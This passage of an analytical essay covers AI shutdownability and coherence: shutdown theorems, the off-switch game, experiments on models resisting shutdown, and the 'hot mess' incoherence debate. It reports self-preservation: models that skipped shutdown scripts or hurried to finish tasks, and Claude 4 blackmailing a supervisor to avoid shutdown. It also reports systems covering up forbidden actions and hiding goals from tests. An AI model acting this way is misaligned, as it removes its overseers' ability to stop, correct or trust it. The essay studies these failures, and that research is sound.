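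*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) shows that such conflicts are hard to avoid. Negative Dominance is the principle that an agent should prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. If an agent's preferences have gaps over a rich enough range of outcomes, they cannot satisfy both this principle and independence. The paper suggests keeping Negative Dominance and giving up independence.

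### What changes when someone asks

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad objects that Thornley's theorem leaves out the request to shut down. He compares the agent to his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog prefers to eat it, but prefers to drop it when told to. Likewise, an agent may prefer to keep running but prefer to stop if asked.

Thorstad gives two reasons why a request might change the agent's choice. First, the request is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, so U may start to look worse than P. Second, an agent that cares about what people want won't be indifferent between obeying a request and evading it, which contradicts the assumption that it doesn't care about tampering.

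An agent can accept shutdown and still be consistent. For example, it can prefer to keep running unless someone tells it to stop. This preference can be complete and transitive, and can have an expected utility representation, as long as outcomes include whether the agent obeyed.

The dispute is then about whether training can reliably produce such a preference. Thornley worries that an agent trained not to tamper might learn to avoid only the methods it encountered in training, or might learn an aversion too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity. Thorstad replies that this matters only if the agent is otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning, a much stronger claim than that it will sometimes fail to do what people want. This is a fair criticism of the theorem as evidence that catastrophe is likely, but it is weaker against POST, which Thornley offers as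 an additional safeguard in case the agent does not care enough.

Thorstad's other complaint is that training agents to be neutral between game lengths hurts their performance. He describes an experiment by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins in a small grid. In one of his examples, there are two coins, and the agent has two moves but can get three more by pressing a button. An ordinary agent learns to press it and collect both coins. An agent trained for neutrality presses it only about half the time, and the loss grows without limit as we add coins that only a longer game can reach. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the problem.

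Some loss of this kind is unavoidable, since the agent is designed not to try to prolong its own life. But in the grid only the agent can extend the game, whereas developers can keep a useful system running themselves. Recklessness may be a bigger problem in practice, because an agent that ignores the chance of shutdown might steal for a small gain even if its operators would almost certainly switch it off for doing so.

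Another option is to give up continuity as well. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proposes giving a shutdown instruction lexical priority, so that no amount of success at the task makes up for evading it. But any reduction in the chance of evasion, however tiny, would then outweigh everything else, so an agent that followed this priority literally might spend all its time checking whether someone had told it to stop.

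### Deferring to a judge

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took a different approach in their 2017 off-switch game. A robot's goal is to satisfy a person's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. It can take an action, do nothing, or propose the action and let the person either approve it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to the person, and doing nothing is worth 0. Acting straight away is worth 1 on average. If the robot defers to a perfect judge, the person approves the action only when it is good, so deferring is worth 5. If the judge makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth

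½ · 10 · (1 − e) + ½ · (−8) · e = 5 − 9e

This is more than 1 only while e is below 4/9. The robot should therefore defer even to a fairly unreliable judge.

The margin shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking straight away is worth 40. Deferring to Alice is worth 40.5 if she always sends the right signal. If she sends the wrong one more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better by booking straight away. She might send the wrong signal because of a bad connection, or because she is lying or deceiving herself about what she wants.

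This assistant can refuse to defer even though its preferences and probabilities are perfectly coherent. Neth distinguishes between hearing someone's view and letting them decide. With an error rate of 2%, the assistant loses nothing by asking Alice for her opinion, but it will book the hotel whatever she says.

Another problem is that an inconsistent agent may not want to hear the answer. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent never expects to lose by getting free information before a decision, if it maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its probabilities by Bayes' rule. Neth points out that agents can rationally refuse free information if they give extra weight to the worst case, which violates the independence axiom, or if they think they might update incorrectly.

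The first example shows the effect of bad updating. Suppose the judge is perfect, but the robot has to interpret the verdict before acting. If the robot expects to draw the wrong conclusion with probability m, asking is worth 5 − 9m. Doubts about its own reasoning therefore weaken its reason to ask just as doubts about the judge do. This problem doesn't arise if the person's decision takes effect automatically, as in the original game.

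Neth argues that any realistic AI should have some doubt about whether it updates its beliefs correctly, because exact updating is computationally intractable in general and physical systems can malfunction.

The benefit of deferring falls gradually as these errors grow, so a slightly incoherent robot that is unsure what people want still has good reason to ask. But any chance of error, however small, removes the guarantee that it will always ask, because a robot could be confident enough in its plan to prefer not to. If the plan is irreversible, failing to ask even once could do permanent harm.

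### Learning what inconsistent people want

The robot in the off-switch game has to learn people's preferences from their behaviour, which is difficult when those people are inconsistent. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* points out that developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers, without letting them say that they can't compare the two. Someone with a preferential gap between the answers may then choose one today and the other tomorrow. The robot mistakes her inability to rank them for a tendency to make errors, so it has less reason to defer to her.

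Other cases are harder to settle. If someone on a diet eats a slice of cake, she may have wanted the cake and acted sensibly, or wanted to lose weight and given in. Her behaviour fits both explanations. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that any pattern of behaviour fits many combinations of preferences and ways of failing to act on them. Choosing the simplest combination doesn't solve the problem, because one very simple explanation is that people always do exactly what they want. To rule this out, the robot needs assumptions about how people go wrong, and it can't get these from behaviour alone.

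### How models respond when told to stop

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues had 13 language models solve a series of maths problems, running a command to fetch each one. Partway through, they warned the models that the next use of the command would trigger a shutdown script. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. Thorstad reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

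The results changed greatly with the instructions:

| Instruction | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with shutdown requests | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Comply even if it interferes with the task | – | – | 67% |
| Shutdown takes priority over literally any other instruction | – | – | 2% |

Most models also resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This is odd, because the system prompt normally takes precedence.

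Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind followed up with clearer instructions. They told three leading models that they could shut themselves down by continuing to use the command for the next task, and the models stopped resisting. This held even when the instructions said the models would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system, which should have increased resistance in a model with a stable goal of surviving. The earlier resistance seems to have come from confusion over which of two instructions to follow, finishing the task or allowing the shutdown.

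In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models on a wider range of tasks. They inserted requests to stop into recordings of unfinished software work and let the models check a signature to see whether a request came from their operator. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B, an open model, failed to comply 0.9% of the time on the first set and 11.7% on the second. The sets also differed in how the models received the request, so the tasks may not explain the whole difference.

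In a smaller test without the signature check, the rate on the second set of tasks rose to 47.5% for Qwen and from 0% to 23% for Anthropic's Fable 5. Some of this caution was reasonable. When the researchers hid fake requests in files, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32, Fable 5 for one, and Qwen for none.

Sensitivity to wording doesn't prove that a model's preferences are inconsistent, because a model that prefers to stop only when its operator really asks will respond differently to genuine and doubtful requests. But this doesn't explain all the variation. In the developer sessions, the models ignored 2.7% of plain requests to stop and only 0.4% of requests that mentioned a human overseer, although they could verify both. In these sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed the signature.

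Many models wrote that they wanted to finish their work first. Some treated a request to stop as a reason to hurry. When Kimi K3 was told to halt because it had used 95% of its budget, it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". A drive to complete the current task explains such cases better than a drive to keep running. But this drive isn't a stable goal in the theorem's sense either, since a model that always ranked finishing above stopping would resist far more often than these models did.

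These experiments mostly test whether models obey a request they have already received, whereas Thornley's theorem is about interfering beforehand. Biyani and colleagues note that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would pass their test perfectly. In an earlier experiment that Thorstad describes, Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. This is much closer to the theorem's "prevent" option, but one invented scenario can't show how stable the underlying preference was. Biyani and colleagues also tested only goals given in the models' instructions. A change of wording might have less effect on a model that had acquired a lasting goal in training.

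## Whether more capable systems become more consistent

Today's language models don't meet most of the conditions of the theorems about ideal agents. If models become more consistent as they improve, the theorems may describe later systems better than current ones. There is some evidence that models do become more consistent. Larger models' choices fit a utility function more closely, and models with more coherent probabilities tend to forecast more accurately. But researchers disagree about whether the trend is general, partly because they use "coherence" to mean different things.

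### The pressure towards coherence

Thornley traces the money-pump argument about AI to Steve Omohundro, who expected self-improving systems to repair their own irrational preferences. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) argues more cautiously that an inconsistent agent wastes resources, so it may reform itself, its developers may retrain it, or less wasteful agents may outcompete it.

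Grace imagines an assistant that offers to buy a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. Its owner now pays $6 a week and gets less than the original $5 membership provided.

We could still call this consistent by supposing that the assistant wanted exactly this series of purchases, just as we can find a utility function for a robot that only twitches. Grace replies that the pressure depends on what is going on inside the system. If the assistant's decisions come from preferences for saving money and for better memberships, and it weighs them differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change, however an observer might describe its behaviour. Grace compares this to two couples sitting in parked cars, one happy to stay there and the other unable to agree on whether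 to go to the mountains or the sea. The second couple will probably drive off once they settle the argument.

Grace also expects an agent that becomes more coherent to want much the same things as before. An agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on a fixed rate, such as twelve, and is unlikely to acquire an unrelated goal. Since it wastes less, it will pursue its original goals more effectively, like a company that stops rotating between three chief executives with different plans. If Grace is right, the pressure towards coherence is also a pressure towards the kind of goal-directed behaviour that worries alignment researchers.

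It is unclear how strong the pressure toward consistency is. Grace points out that people still make inconsistent choices in Allais's paradox after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. But engineers can change an AI much faster than evolution changes people, so human evolution may be a poor guide to AI.

### What the pressure misses

This kind of pressure removes only the inconsistencies that someone exploits or penalises. Suppose a model gives contradictory advice in a situation that comes up once in a million conversations. A training run of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of including that situation. If people have a billion conversations with the model, it will come up about a thousand times.

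Training that scores one answer at a time can penalise wrong answers without penalising contradictions between answers. Where a question has no agreed answer, such training might not penalise contradictions at all. For example, it might not penalise a model whose answer about which of two moral violations is worse changes when the order of the options is swapped.

Developers can often reduce a fault they know how to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten faults with public benchmarks, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and complying with prompts designed to get around safety training. The best methods significantly reduced the faults. The improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents hadn't trained against, to audits with longer conversations,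 and to models more than four times as large.

Shaping a model's overall character seems to be harder. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of models, Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results on the ten faults. Developers can use a deception benchmark to find where a fix has failed, but a model's character has to guide its behaviour in far more situations than any benchmark covers. A model trained this way might resemble Elga and Rayo's fragmented agent, with preferences that are orderly within each familiar kind of situation but conflict across them.

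A forum essay, *Superintelligence isn't Approximated by a Rational Agent*, argues that superintelligence would require inconsistent preferences because it would have to explore the unknown. Its example is a scientist who searches for alien life without knowing whether this will lead to an invasion, a peaceful meeting or just a Nobel Prize. The essay argues that these outcomes are so different that the search has no fixed place in the scientist's ranking. But uncertainty about outcomes doesn't make preferences inconsistent, and expected utility theory is designed to rank such gambles. If the scientist can't assign any probabilities, the result may be a preferential gap between the search and safer projects. Money pumps give an agent little reason to close such a gap.

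### The hot mess theory

In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that agents behave less coherently as they become more intelligent. To test this, he asked scientist acquaintances to list 60 entities, made up of AI models, living things, well-known people and institutions. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. These six were asked how well a single utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity is from being a self-undermining "hot mess".

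In each category, entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have understood "coherence" in different ways.

Some survey respondents may have judged how easy an entity is to describe. One reply to the survey imagines an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. An agent pursuing a goal would pull the lever when it needed water. The tree won't, but it still seems coherent because a simple model predicts its behavior. For institutions, fame could explain the result. If an institution needs either intelligence or a clear purpose to become well known, the well-known ones that lack one will usually have the other, even if the two are unrelated among institutions in general. The survey is therefore better evidence of how people use the word "coherent" than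 of how AI will develop.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a team that included Sohl-Dickstein, replaced these opinions with measurements. They gave a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one. Variance measures how much its answers scatter around their own average. Error incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

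Error incoherence = Variance / Error

Suppose two models write programs that have to pass ten tests. Model A always fails the same three tests, while model B passes each test 70% of the time. Both fail 30% of tests on average. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, all of model A's error is bias, so its error incoherence is 0. For model B, the average result on each test is 0.7, so Bias² is 0.3² = 0.09 and the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Its error incoherence is 0.21/0.30, or 70%.

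Because error incoherence is a share, it can rise while a model becomes steadier:

| Model | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Larger | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 50% |

The larger model's answers have half the variance and a quarter of the total error. Its error incoherence is still twice as high, because bias fell more than variance.

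Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models. Newer systems have since overtaken all of these models. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions from GPQA and MMLU, repairing real software, and answering questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For multiple choice, they mainly used a version of the split designed for probabilities, but other versions gave similar results.

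| Comparison | Effect on error incoherence |
|---|---|
| Questions that take more reasoning or more actions | Higher on all tasks |
| Longer attempts compared with shorter attempts at the same question | Much higher, with similar accuracy |
| Larger reasoning budget | Slightly lower, except for Sonnet 4 |
| Larger Qwen3 models on easy questions | Lower |
| Larger Qwen3 models on the hardest questions | Unchanged or higher, but the trend is noisy |
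| Larger models trained to imitate an optimiser | Higher |
| Averaging several answers | Lower |

The link with reasoning length is the most robust of these results. It was almost the same for every size of Qwen3 on the science questions, although the larger models answered more of them correctly. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every attempt.

In the optimiser experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a simple mathematical function step by step. Larger models got closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues take this to mean that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

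Averaging reduces variance but not bias. Averaging four independent answers from the larger model in the first table would reduce variance from 0.05 to 0.0125 and error incoherence from 50% to 20%. Averaging works for exam questions, but an agent that has deleted a file can't average that attempt with three others in which it kept the file.

In their summary of the study, Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still worry about AI that consistently pursues a goal its developers mistakenly trained it to pursue.

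### Inconsistent errors and inconsistent goals

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post by RobertM, objects that error incoherence isn't what people normally mean by incoherence. Suppose a model has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all its error comes from variance, so it counts as highly incoherent, but its total error is so small that this incoherence is no reason to think it couldn't pursue a harmful goal. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question has no variance, so it counts as perfectly coherent.

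The objection is right about the kinds of consistency that matter for the theorems. The fruit agent has cyclic preferences, so even if it made the same choices in every run and had no variance, it could still be money-pumped. Measuring error incoherence also requires a correct answer to compare with, whereas the axioms of expected utility theory don't specify which preferences are correct.

In the comments on the post, one reader defends the measure as evidence about goals. The reader argues that a capable system with the wrong goal should usually fail in the same way each time, like a video game agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin. If a system's failures are scattered, confusion is a more likely explanation. RobertM replies that a system hiding its goals would look friendly during the tests, and its failures would seem random. The defence seems reasonable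 for failures that show up in tests, but it doesn't help much in judging a system that behaves well until it has an opportunity to act on hidden goals.

RobertM also argues that the small models in the optimiser experiment had high bias because they lacked skill, not because they had a different goal. Bias that comes from inability shrinks as models grow, and this decline is weak evidence about whether a skilled model would have the right goal.

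The link with reasoning length may also have a simpler explanation. Another commenter points out that models reason longer on harder questions and make more mistakes on them. More mistakes alone wouldn't increase the share of error that comes from variance, since a model can also give the same wrong answer to a hard question every time. Hägele and colleagues also held difficulty constant by comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question. But for some questions, a short argument may be able to make only one answer plausible, while a long argument could do so for several. Longer attempts at these questions would then produce more varied answers, whichever model made them. The study therefore shows that longer reasoning goes with more scattered errors, but not that it causes them.

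RobertM complains that the paper emphasised the few experiments in which error incoherence rose with model size, although in most it stayed the same or fell. The researchers' own summary now describes the relationship between size and incoherence as inconsistent.

One of the researchers replied that the team agreed with some of the criticism. The researcher accepted that the word "coherence" had confused readers and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The reply also noted that the study didn't measure other kinds of coherence, such as whether the errors within a single conversation are consistent. The researcher conceded that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence. An abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on a conference website still uses "incoherence". A later version of the paper uses "error-incoherence",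 but its abstract still predicts that AI will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

### Easy questions, asked again

More recent models still make inconsistent mistakes on simple tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. Under the strictest test, a model passes a family only if it succeeds consistently across repeated attempts and across the variants.

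The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On the strictest test, they passed an average of 86% of the families, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. A drop of this size doesn't require contradictory beliefs. If a model has an independent 3% chance of error on each answer, it will get four in a row right only about 89% of the time. But the lower figure matters more to someone who wants to leave a model to work unsupervised.

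Among 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, even the weakest could solve 98.5% of the families at least some of the time, but the share each model solved consistently ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. On these tasks, the better models are better almost entirely because they are more consistent. This fits the Qwen3 result, in which larger models had lower error incoherence on easy questions.

The improvement is uneven, though. Questions about what is visible in an image accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with these than with text questions. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the scores don't represent easy questions in general. They argue that ordinary benchmarks show the best that models can do but not how reliably they do it. If so, developers who use these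 benchmarks to guide training may do little to reduce the inconsistencies that remain.

### Whether inconsistency makes a system safe

An inconsistent system can still do a lot of harm. A reply to *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* points out that people are far less coherent than amoebas by the standard of that essay's survey, yet they kill amoebas whenever they pour bleach down a drain. A comment on *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* makes the same point about gorillas, whose fate depends on humans even though humans often sabotage themselves.

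Another reply to Sohl-Dickstein suggests measuring overall competence by multiplying intelligence by coherence. A system ten times as intelligent as another and half as coherent would then be five times as competent. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows how to measure either quantity on such a scale. But if competence works this way, a decline in coherence wouldn't be reassuring unless it outpaced the growth in intelligence.

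Some harms also don't require a stable goal. If an agent takes a destructive action in one run in 1,000, it will do so about ten times in 10,000 runs, whatever it does in the others. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have already directed cyberattacks at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Any inconsistency in these systems' goals didn't prevent the incidents.

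Inconsistency protects more against long harmful plans than short ones, because an agent that keeps changing its aims will rarely finish a long plan. But it would also ruin a long software project or scientific study. As several commenters on RobertM's post observe, AI companies want systems that can do such work. The companies therefore have a strong commercial reason to remove the inconsistency that now makes long harmful plans difficult.

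Developers have less reason to make a system's aims the same in every run if it finishes each task. A future agent might carry out long plans competently while pursuing somewhat different aims on different occasions. Its errors could look incoherent to a researcher who compared many runs. But within any one run, it might come close to the ideally consistent agent described in the theorems, and it could do serious damage if that run were long enough.
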